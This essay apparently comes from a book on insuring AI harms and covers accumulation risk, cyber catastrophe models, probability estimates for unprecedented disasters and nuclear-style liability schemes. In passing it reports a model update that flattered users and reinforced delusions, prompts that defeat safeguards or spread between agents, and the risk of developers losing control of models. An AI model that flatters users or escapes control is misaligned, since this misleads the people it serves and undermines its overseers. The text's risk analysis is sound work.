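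That question assumes that everyone else keeps using the product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this assumption matters by running experiments with college students, using real incentives. TikTok and Instagram made the students better off by the standard measure, but the result turned negative once the researchers counted the platforms' effects on people who don't use them. A student may wish TikTok didn't exist but stay on it only because leaving alone means missing out. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a summary of an earlier draft, reports that users would pay an average of $24 to eliminate TikTok and $6 to eliminate Instagram.

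Chatbots could be a similar trap, despite the $172 billion figure. To find out, researchers would need to ask users how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots while everyone else kept them, and then how much they would want, or pay, if everyone they knew gave them up too. They would also have to ask people who don't use chatbots. But people can only put a price on effects they know about, so these surveys would not detect the 20,000 missing loans.

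### Asbestos and claims that arrive late

Insurers have dealt with slow, widespread harm before. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after a worker inhales the fibres. Many old liability policies covered injury during the policy year no matter how late the claim arrived, so insurers owed money on claims nobody had made yet. Actuaries set aside reserves for these losses, which they call incurred but not reported.

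Actuaries usually estimate reserves for claims that have yet to arrive from the pattern of earlier claims. If 20% of claims normally arrive within ten years, and 1,000 have arrived in that time, an actuary expects 5,000 in total and reserves for another 4,000. If only 8% of the new claims actually arrive within ten years, the total will be 12,500, and the reserve will be 7,500 claims short.

Actuaries estimating asbestos losses had no completed pattern of past claims to work from. In the 1990s the rating agency A.M. Best estimated that US insurers would eventually pay about $40 billion. It raised the estimate to $65 billion in 2001 and later to $100 billion. Actuaries also tried working forward from the number of exposed workers and their risk of disease, but even with a perfect medical forecast they couldn't have predicted who would sue. Many claims came from people who didn't have cancer,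 and as the asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies with weaker links to the material.

An AI reserve could err in the opposite direction, covering every claim but missing most of the harm. Asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, so a patient with that diagnosis has a good idea of the cause. A rejected borrower or a lonely teenager has no similar evidence that an AI system harmed them. But if courts began to accept statistical proof of harm, years of unclaimed losses could become claims all at once. To estimate those losses, an insurer would need to know which model version a lender used for each applicant, so lenders should keep that information when they replace a model.

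### Harms that resist a price

Some people object to pricing certain harms at all. If a lending model rejects an applicant because of race, the applicant suffers an insult as well as a loss of, say, $500. Putting a price on the insult suggests that it is acceptable for a lender to inflict it if the profit is large enough. Prices based on willingness to pay also depend on income, so a rich person's humiliation would count for more than a poor person's. Democratic trust is even harder to price, because its value depends on citizens sharing it.

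Defenders of pricing reply that decision-makers implicitly value these things anyway. If the lender refuses to spend $12 million on a fix that would save applicants $10 million, it has decided that sparing 20,000 people the indignity isn't worth the remaining $2 million, or $100 per person. Analysts can present that break-even figure without claiming to know what dignity is worth. In 2010, the US Justice Department similarly calculated that one costly requirement in its rules on wheelchair access to toilets would be worthwhile if users valued the added safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at a few cents a visit.

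The reply works well for the lender's choice of safeguards, but not every harm can be weighed against the cost of preventing it. Where the law forbids racial discrimination, the lender has to stop it even if the fix fails a cost-benefit test. The break-even method also requires an estimate of how much harm a measure would prevent. For trust in elections, researchers would first have to find out how much AI has changed it. Until they do, an analyst can report survey results in percentage points but should leave the dollar figure blank.

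## Estimating losses that hit many firms at once

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. A failure at a company that thousands of firms depend on could lead to thousands of claims in a week, whereas a lending model's small errors may never lead to a claim.

### Why selling more policies stops helping

Selling more policies steadies the average loss per policy only if the losses are independent. A shared cause puts a floor under the variation.

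Suppose a system-wide failure happens with probability q each year. The average loss per policy is S in a year with the failure and O in an ordinary year. The overall mean is (1 − q)O + qS. An ordinary year falls below that mean by q(S − O), and a failure year exceeds it by (1 − q)(S − O). Squaring those gaps and weighting them by their probabilities gives the formula that Xu and colleagues use for AI agents:

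minimum variance = q(1 − q)(S − O)²

The number of policies doesn't appear in it. If q is 1%, S is $10 million and O is $100,000, then:

mean = 0.99 × $0.1 million + 0.01 × $10 million = $0.199 million

minimum standard deviation = √(0.01 × 0.99) × $9.9 million = $0.985 million

Suppose each policy's loss also varies for reasons specific to that policy, with a standard deviation of $1 million. Selling more policies averages out this variation but not the variation the policies share.

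| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared cause | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| 100 | $100,000 | $990,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $985,000 |

An insurer with 1,000 of these policies that charged only the expected loss would collect $199 million a year. It would pay out about $100 million in an ordinary year and $10 billion in a failure year, so it would need about a century of surpluses to pay for one failure.

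Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for shared failures, even if they price each customer's policy well. A $1 million policy limit would reduce the minimum standard deviation to about $90,000, if it left the ordinary average unchanged. But each customer would bear $9 million of its own loss in a system-wide failure. Reinsurers can absorb more of the system-wide loss because they also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unrelated to software.

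### NotPetya and the war exclusion

The NotPetya malware spread in 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data on the computers it reached. It infected hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. Bateman, in a report on cyber insurance for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes the attack to the Russian government.

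Insurers bore about $3.3 billion of that, according to Artemis, a reinsurance news service. Most of it came from property policies that covered lost income, with smaller amounts from professional liability and kidnap and ransom policies. An actuary who added up only the exposure on cyber policies would have missed most of the insured loss.

The drug company Merck claimed on its property policies for losses from the NotPetya attack, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile/warlike action". In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against eight of the insurers, with $699 million of cover in dispute. The court said it would have to stretch the word "hostile" to its limit to apply the exclusion, according to Sams (2023), *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*. The state's supreme court agreed to hear the case, but the parties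 settled confidentially first, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

The wording of an exclusion can be a shared cause of losses. Suppose an insurer has 100 policies with the same war exclusion, each facing a $7 million claim, and thinks the exclusion has an even chance of holding up in court. Its expected payout is $350 million, but a single ruling could make the actual payout zero or $700 million.

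### CrowdStrike and the waiting period

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. The update expected 21 data fields, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and estimates that cyber insurance will cover only 10% to 20% of those losses. Estimated average losses ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The other estimates of the insured loss cover the worldwide market.

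| Event | Estimated total loss | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $3.3 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (Parametrix) | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (Guy Carpenter) | Not given here | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (CyberCube) | Not given here | $400 million to $1.5 billion |

Insurers paid a small share partly because policies had low limits and large deductibles. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) adds that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, and that many could recover before their waiting period ended. A waiting period is the number of hours, typically 4 to 12, that an outage must last before the insurer starts paying for lost income.

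CyberCube, a risk modelling firm, estimated the loss at 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums and thought it could be the largest single event in the history of dedicated cyber insurance. Insured losses from short outages are a poor guide to losses from long ones because policies have waiting periods. With an eight-hour waiting period, an insurer pays for one hour of a nine-hour outage and 16 hours of a 24-hour outage.

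Losses from even a recent, well-documented event can be hard to estimate. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lasted up to 12 hours and affected more than 70,000 organisations. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD outages* cites a CyberCube estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses.

### How cyber catastrophe models work

Insurers have too few of these events to fit a distribution to, so they build the losses up from scenarios. A modeller usually works through four steps:

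1. Map which policyholders depend on which suppliers.
2. Write scenarios, such as a long cloud outage or malware that spreads through common software.
3. Give each scenario an annual probability and estimate each customer's loss, applying the terms of its policy.
4. Simulate many years and plot the total losses as a loss exceedance curve.

Carrier Management (2019) describes an early study by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube that ran 23 scenarios on a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio. Lost income made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider, so the loss estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of the outage.

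Suppose 400 of an insurer's 1,000 customers rely on one cloud provider. Each of the 400 loses $50,000 for every hour offline and has a policy with an eight-hour waiting period and a $2 million limit.

| Outage | Assumed annual probability | Insurer pays each customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 10% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 24 hours | 2% | $0.8 million | $320 million |
| 72 hours | 0.5% | $2 million (the limit) | $800 million |

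Insurers often summarise the curve by its 1-in-200-year loss, the amount that a year's losses have a 0.5% chance of reaching. Here it is $800 million, but it would have been $320 million if the modeller had given the 72-hour outage a probability of 0.25%. No cloud provider's record is long enough to show which probability is right.

### How far the models disagree

Guy Carpenter ran three commercial models on the same worldwide cyber market, with estimated premiums of $16.6 billion in 2024.

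| Model | 1-in-50-year insured loss | 1-in-200-year insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss is larger than the other two models' 1-in-200-year losses. An insurer's choice of model therefore determines whether it expects a $25 billion loss twice a century or less than once in two centuries. Regional results can differ even more. For Asia and the Pacific, CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss is more than five times Cyence's.

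The models' loss estimates have barely converged. Carrier Management (2023) reported Guy Carpenter's earlier comparison, in which the highest estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss was 2.1 times the lowest. In the later comparison, it was 2.3 times the lowest. For the 1-in-50-year loss, the ratio fell from 4.4 to 3.7.

Guy Carpenter attributes the disagreement to the lack of catastrophic claims, which forces modellers to rely heavily on expert judgement. Coalition reviewed Guy Carpenter's figures and concluded that modellers lack a shared understanding of what a realistic extreme event looks like. Even if the models agreed, they could all be wrong, because experts can share a mistaken assumption. But a twofold disagreement about a 1-in-200-year loss is narrow enough to be useful, since all three models put that loss above what insurers collect in premiums.

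### Where AI failures could accumulate

Trout and colleagues report that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. A defect at one of them could affect thousands of firms through products made by companies that have never dealt with one another.

Suppose the policies in the opening example were split equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. The minimum standard deviation would fall from $0.985 million to $0.57 million, or to about $0.1 million with 100 equal providers. The insurer would face failures more often, but each would affect fewer customers.

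Model providers aren't the only shared cause that Trout and colleagues identify, and some are much easier to map than others.

| Shared cause | Example | Can an insurer count the customers exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A faulty model update | Yes, by asking which models they use |
| Cloud provider | A regional outage | Yes, though a supplier may depend on another cloud |
| Popular application or tool | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce agents that could leak customer data | Partly, since some tools are hidden inside other products |
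| Weakness common to many models | A prompt that defeats every model's safeguards | Nearly all may be exposed |
| Change in the law | A ruling that expands liability for AI errors | Yes, by jurisdiction |
| Interaction between agents | Agents reacting to one another, as trading algorithms do in a flash crash | No, because nobody has mapped the connections |

Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, both of which should limit the damage from an outage. A backup is much less useful when the main model keeps running but gives bad answers, because nothing triggers the switch. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and took a week to reverse the change after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A similar change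 that made refund agents too generous could cost retailers money until it was reversed.

Backups can also spread a failure. If one provider goes down and its customers all switch at once, the extra demand could overload the others, so treating the three providers as independent would understate the risk.

Attacks that would affect many providers' models at once have so far caused no major loss. Researchers have demonstrated malicious prompts that spread from one agent to another, but only as proofs of concept. Failures caused by interactions between large populations of agents are even harder to assess, and Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study them full-time.

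They want modelling firms to write formal AI catastrophe scenarios with estimates of the largest probable losses. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* also calls for models that explicitly treat computing, cloud and model providers as shared points of failure. For now, insurers manage the risk mainly with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

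AI can also cause simultaneous losses at firms that don't use it, by helping people find flaws in common software. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Nobody could exploit the bugs at the time, so PHP's maintainers left them alone. A team at the security company Calif later developed working attacks with some help from AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*).

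The maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. *NSA warns of critical website flaw* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Wikipedia and European government websites had gone offline, and that insurers feared one flaw could hit thousands of policyholders. The rating agency AM Best called it a kind of systemic risk that had long worried cyber insurers, according to *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026).

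*PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reports that attack attempts surged within hours of the fixes and soon reached the millions. But by 30 October, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) reports that claims had not arrived in volume by 4 November.

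Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, gave two explanations. First, claims normally arrive weeks after a break-in, when the criminals demand a ransom or the victim discovers a theft. Second, attackers had to tailor their code to each combination of PHP version and setup, and the vulnerable servers ran dozens of versions. If 700 of an insurer's 1,000 customers use PHP but an attack succeeds against only 2% of them, it reaches 14 customers. The 70% figure measures how many customers could be exposed to some attack, not how many the same attack would hit.

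That protection may be temporary. Hinton cites a security training company's report that researchers used AI to finish in a week what had once taken a top team months. If attackers can adapt their code that quickly, the variety of versions in use will offer less protection. CyberCube and Moody's expect losses to be spread over time rather than concentrated in a single catastrophe, so October's near miss could still produce a long series of claims.

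Unlike with PHP, many customers of a hosted AI model use the same copy, so a flaw can affect them all without any tailoring, although their instructions and permissions still differ. But the provider can also repair the model for everyone at once, whereas the median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to fix half of its software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. An insurer should therefore generally assume that a hosted model's failure reaches more customers but ends sooner.

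### Measuring exposure and guessing probability

An insurer can already measure its exposure to a shared provider by asking each customer which models it uses, what those models can do and whether it has a backup. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this information across the industry. The 80% market share can't replace it, because an insurer's own customers may depend much more heavily on one provider than the market as a whole.

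Suppose 800 of an insurer's 2,000 customers run refund agents on the same provider's model. A faulty update costs each one $150,000 over a weekend, as it did the retailer, and the insurer pays $125,000 of that after a single deductible:

800 × $125,000 = $100 million

The insurer can refine that figure by checking how many customers use the affected model and how many cap their agents' refunds. It can't find the annual probability of such an update this way, and it has no records that would settle the question. In the earlier pricing example, the retailer's premium included a factor of 1.5 for shared failures, which added $1,080 to its expected loss. That is equivalent to a 0.9% annual chance of paying $125,000. An underwriter who thought the chance was 5% would instead add $6,250, which is more than the entire $4,629 premium.

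The insurer can still limit its losses without agreeing on a probability. If it can afford to lose $50 million in this scenario, it could accept no more than 400 such customers on any one provider's models. But if it had 400 on each of the three providers' models, a weakness common to all the models could cost it $150 million.

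## Putting a probability on a catastrophe that has never happened

No AI system has yet caused a disaster costing $100 billion, so anyone estimating the annual probability of one has to start from a count of zero. Insurers have more to work with when they estimate cyber risk. They may not know how often a faulty update will hit thousands of customers at once, but they have seen faulty updates before.

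### Four years without a disaster

If disasters arrive independently, the 95% upper limit on their annual rate after n years without one is about 3/n, just as it was for leaks in n test conversations. It is the rate λ at which an empty record would be only 5% likely:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = 2.996 / n

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the world has had four years of widely used chatbots. That puts the upper limit at 0.75 disasters a year and the lower limit at zero. The expected annual loss from a $100 billion disaster could therefore be anywhere from zero to $75 billion. Lowering the upper limit to one disaster in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without a disaster.

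Starting from an opinion and updating it doesn't help much either. Suppose one analyst expects a disaster every 1,000 years and another expects one every ten, and each treats the annual rate as exponentially distributed with that average. After four years without a disaster, their estimates are one in 1,004 years and one in 14, so the gap between them has narrowed only from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 72.

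Nuclear engineers pool experience across reactors, so 400 reactors running for a year provide 400 reactor-years of it. Pooling works less well for AI, because a billion people using the same few models don't provide a billion independent trials, and a disaster may depend more on what the most capable system can do than on how many people use it.

Even four years overstates the relevant experience, because most of the record comes from weaker systems. Trout and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. If only the eight months since then count, the upper limit rises to 4.5 disasters a year.

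The risk of human extinction is also hard to estimate from the historical record, because anyone alive to check it will find no extinctions, whether the annual risk was one in a million or one in ten. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate such risks. Philosophers dispute how much the effect matters, since survival is still less likely when the risk is high. But even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, four years of survival is very little evidence.

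### When the tail has no average

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that some catastrophes defeat expected-loss calculations altogether. His "dismal theorem" has three main premises:

- Losses have a heavy tail, because people must estimate how bad things could get from limited data.
- An extra dollar is worth more the poorer people are, and its value has no ceiling as their income approaches zero.
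- Losses can come arbitrarily close to everything people have.

These imply that an extra dollar after the catastrophe has infinite expected value, so society should give up almost anything today to secure it.

A simple example shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that people end up with less than half of today's income, a 0.25% chance of less than a quarter, and so on. Suppose also that each halving of income makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Each further halving is then half as likely but counts four times as much, so it adds twice as much as the previous one to the expected value of an extra dollar. That sum grows without limit, even though nobody loses more than they have.

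William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If an extra dollar had unlimited value near zero income, people would pay nearly everything to remove the tiniest risk of ruin. But people accept a small risk of death to drive to the shops. If the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, however high, the total is finite. Nordhaus also argued that society can learn and change course before the worst happens. This is less reassuring for an AI-assisted attack that is over in a weekend than for climate change, which allows decades to respond.

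Nordhaus is right about the infinity. An infinite expected loss would be useless for decisions anyway, because a safeguard that halved it would leave it infinite. But Weitzman's worry still holds in a weaker form, because the expected loss then depends on a ceiling that nobody knows how to set. Nuclear accident costs raise the same problem in dollars. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) fitted a Pareto distribution to them and found that the expected damage was infinite unless the researchers capped the largest possible loss. With a tail index of 0.7, for example, raising the cap from $100 billion to $1 trillion would roughly double the expected loss, even if the accident data stayed the same.

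### When the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg raise a different objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Experts make mistakes, and the chance of a serious mistake is often far larger than the tiny probability they report. A reader should therefore combine two cases:

probability of disaster = (chance the analysis is sound × its estimate) + (chance it is flawed × probability of disaster in that case)

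Suppose a safety study puts the chance of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 a year. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the study missed something important, in which case the true figure is 1 in 400:

90% × 1/20,000 + 10% × 1/400 = 0.0295%, or about 1 in 3,400

The reader's doubt about the study contributes 85% of that total. Capable people do make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion.

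A flawed study can underestimate a small risk by much more than it can overestimate it, even if both errors are equally likely. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 can be too high by at most 1 in 20,000, because a probability can't be below zero.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows the probability of disaster if the study is flawed. A critic could make anything look dangerous by choosing an alarming number for that probability. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to think the disaster is plausible. A second study also helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two studies agree and the chance that both are flawed is only 1%, the estimate in the example falls to about 1 in 13,400.

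The objection matters most when somebody claims a risk is tiny. If an analyst puts the probability of an AI disaster at 10%, and there is a one-in-ten chance the correct figure is 20%, the combined estimate rises only to 11%. A claim of one in a million would need far more confidence in the analysis than anyone can reasonably have about AI.

### What the nuclear estimates counted

The two reactor figures in that example are real. Insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout and colleagues base their claim that nuclear insurers set accurate prices on these figures.

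Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, traces the insurers' figure to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 study by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on paying to dismantle old plants. Chernick and colleagues inferred the 1 in 400 frequency of core damage from premiums, and no insurer published it as a forecast. The government figure comes from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, or Rasmussen report. Trout cites a 1992 commission study, based on actual events at reactors, as showing that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

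An earlier calculation shows how the inference works. The economist Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, describes an estimate that Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, made in 1973. Insurers charged $1,000 a year for each additional $1 million of liability cover between $40 million and $95 million, and 58% of premiums were available to pay claims:

$1,000 × 58% / $1,000,000 = 0.058%, or about 1 in 1,700 reactor-years

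By coincidence, Denenberg prepared this for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. Wood reports that claims from the public came to $25 million. An accident of that size had happened after about 500 reactor-years, whereas the same premiums implied one every 1,060 reactor-years and the Rasmussen report implied one every 33,000.

These figures are for different kinds of event. A reactor core can melt without much harm to people nearby, as happened at Three Mile Island. *Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems* gives a separate Rasmussen estimate for a meltdown that also breaches the containment building and releases radioactivity.

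| Event | Insurers' premiums | Rasmussen report |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage or meltdown | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Public claims the size of Three Mile Island's | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Public claims of $40 million to $95 million | 1 in 1,700 | Not given here |
| Meltdown with a release into the atmosphere | Not given here | 1 in 200,000 |

The comparison is fairest for claims the size of Three Mile Island's. The premiums implied a 38% chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years, while the Rasmussen report implied only 1.5%. The accident is strong evidence against the lower estimate, though one accident can't establish a rate. Denenberg's figure is better evidence of foresight than Chernick and colleagues' 1 in 400, which they published two years after the accident.

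The insurers' estimate fits the worldwide record less well. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000. There would have been at least 25 events at the insurers' rate, and probably one or none at the Rasmussen rate. By this measure, the insurers' figure was 5 to 12 times too high and the Rasmussen figure 4 to 10 times too low.

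Later safety improvements may explain part of the insurers' error. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* finds that accidents and lesser incidents became less frequent after the 1970s. Insurers therefore seem to have judged the plants of their own time well, though they did not predict the long-run accident rate.

### Why the insurers came closer

The Rasmussen team used fault trees and similar diagrams to try to list every sequence of failures that could end in a serious accident, then added up the probabilities. Wood notes that any sequence they missed would make the total too low. Jackson and colleagues consider this a worse problem for advanced AI, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail.

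Insurers set prices by judgement, without needing a complete list, and stood to lose money if they charged too little. But they had reasons to charge more than the expected loss, and converting a premium into a probability counts that extra charge as risk. Above $40 million of cover, the price stayed at $1,000 per million even though larger accidents were presumably rarer. The manager of the insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 may therefore partly measure the lowest price insurers would accept.

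That caution was useful when the official estimate was far too low, but it isn't the same as knowing the probability. Insurers who overcharge for every unfamiliar risk will look wise after any disaster, even though their prices are too high the rest of the time.

Nuclear accidents were also a danger everybody already recognised. Trout's review of other catastrophes finds that insurers did much worse when they hadn't thought of the danger. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but property insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses on business interruption cover. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. An AI premium might reflect the risk of a cyberattack or an engineered virus, which insurers can read about, but it won't include a kind of disaster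 that nobody has imagined.

### Why a premium can't express extinction

The nuclear premiums contain no information about accidents above $95 million, because insurers wouldn't sell more cover at any price. A premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay:

expected payment = probability × the smallest of the loss, the policy limit and the insurer's available capital

Suppose an insurer sells a policy with a $1 billion limit against an AI disaster that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. It expects to pay $1 million a year whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. If the insurer has only $10 billion of capital and sells 50 of these policies against the same disaster, it has the judgment-proof problem too, because it can pay each customer only $200 million. Its expected payment then falls to $200,000 a year per policy.

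An insurer's expected payout for human extinction is zero, because no customer would survive to make a claim and no insurer would survive to pay it. An insurer would lose nothing by covering extinction for free, whether the annual probability was 0.001% or 10%, so a low premium is not evidence that AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against the risk of extinction, but suggest that covering related risks may help control this one. For instance, an insurer that pays for smaller accidents in which a developer loses control of a model has a reason to insist on better monitoring. That monitoring helps to the extent that it would also prevent an accident that kills everyone.

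### Where private cover stops

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones, in which they include AI-enabled bioterrorism and a widespread loss of control over AI systems. The $50 billion line is a rule of thumb, but it is consistent with what happened after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Private insurers could pay the $32.5 billion in insured losses, but they then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. According to Trout, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

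Four kinds of arrangement could cover more. They differ mainly in who would have to find the money.

| Proposal | Who pays after a disaster | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | AI developers, jointly | There are few members, and one disaster could hurt them all |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors who put up money in advance | Investors know much less than developers |
| Price-Anderson style scheme | Insurers, then developers, then the government | Somebody has to set the cap on liability |
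| Government as last-resort insurer | Taxpayers | Developers may take more risks if the cover is cheap |

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Suppose five developers each have a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster and owing $50 billion. If they form a mutual and split any loss equally, each instead has roughly a 5% annual chance of owing $10 billion. The expected cost to each is still $500 million a year, but a developer is more likely to be able to pay $10 billion than $50 billion.

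The more important benefit may be that every member has a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities set up a body to inspect one another's plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how this body helped to remove a utility's chief executive by sharing warnings the company had ignored. The weakness of an AI mutual is that a disaster might destroy investors' confidence in every developer just when the mutual needed their money.

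Investors who buy a catastrophe bond receive high interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is held in a trust so that it is available when the issuer needs it. Some supporters also hope that bond prices would show what investors think the risk is. But if a bond pays 5% a year more than a safe investment, the extra interest covers both the expected loss and a charge for uncertainty, as nuclear premiums did. Bond investors, like insurers, also rely on past data that AI lacks, according to an article in AI Frontiers. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues. They also can't price extinction, because no investor would be alive to collect or lose money.

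### Price-Anderson as a model

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Wood explains that private insurers provided $60 million of cover for an accident, the government added $500 million, and victims couldn't sue the plant's owner for more than that total.

The layers are now much larger. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, owners buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the industry's plant operators contribute, bringing the total available to more than $16 billion. Even that might not be enough. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* reports that people evacuated after the 2011 Fukushima accident had received over ¥11 trillion (roughly $70 billion) by late 2025. The layers are smaller in countries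 that follow the Paris Convention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states.

An article from the Cato Institute describes Price-Anderson as an implicit subsidy, because owners don't pay for harm above the cap. Trout and colleagues respond that the scheme has earned the government a modest net income. Both can be true, because the government has collected fees for decades without an American accident large enough to reach its layer, so its profit doesn't show whether the fees cover the risk.

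*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. Trout's 2024 proposal would make the developer of an advanced model liable for a catastrophe without proof of fault, protect other companies in the supply chain from claims, and require the developer to carry insurance. It would also cap liability, because Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubts that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make them more careful.

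The nuclear scheme would be harder to copy with so few companies. To raise $16 billion after a disaster, five developers would have to pay $3.2 billion each. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over which events count as an "AI incident". Investigators know the site and operator of a reactor accident, but they might never find out whose model helped to design a virus.

The government will probably pay for some losses above any cap, even if it hasn't promised to, because voters will expect relief after a disaster. Trout and colleagues would prefer it to commit beforehand, so that it could require security measures and premiums in return. They contrast Price-Anderson with the US terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy. There is some evidence that the terrorism programme encourages risk-taking.

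A government that charges for this cover still has to choose a probability, but it may not need a precise one. Suppose it covers losses between $50 billion and $150 billion. If it assumes a 0.1% annual chance of a disaster that uses up all $100 billion of this cover, the premium is $100 million a year for the entire industry. If it assumes 1%, the premium is $1 billion. Assuming 1% when the true chance is 0.1% would overcharge the industry by $900 million a year, which is about 0.2% of the $400 billion that technology companies will spend annually on AI infrastructure, according to projections cited by Trout and colleagues. The opposite mistake would leave taxpayers bearing $900 million a year in expected losses that premiums don't cover.

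## Building scenario estimates from capability tests and expert judgement

There have been no AI disasters, so a government can't use past frequency to judge whether the annual chance of one is 0.1% or 1%. But it can divide a possible disaster into steps and estimate how likely each one is, because some of the steps have happened many times and researchers can test others.

Criminals who want to shut down a company that processes card payments have to get into its network, reach the payment systems and disable them. Perhaps nobody has seen all three steps happen at such a company, but security firms know a good deal about how often criminals get into networks.

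### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers often draw the steps as a tree. A fault tree starts with a feared disaster and branches backwards into its possible causes. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as the break-in, and branches forwards into its possible outcomes. For example, an alarm may or may not catch the intruders, and each branch has its own probability. Working forwards may also lead to a disaster that nobody had in mind.

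If an attack needs every step to succeed, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. With illustrative chances of 50%, 20% and 10% for the three steps:

50% × 20% × 10% = 1%

Sometimes either of two routes is enough. The criminals might have a one-in-four chance of getting in with stolen passwords and a one-in-three chance of getting in through a software flaw. If they can try both, and the two are independent, they fail only if both routes fail:

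1 − (3/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

If trying one route would alert the company and close off the other, their best chance is only one in three.

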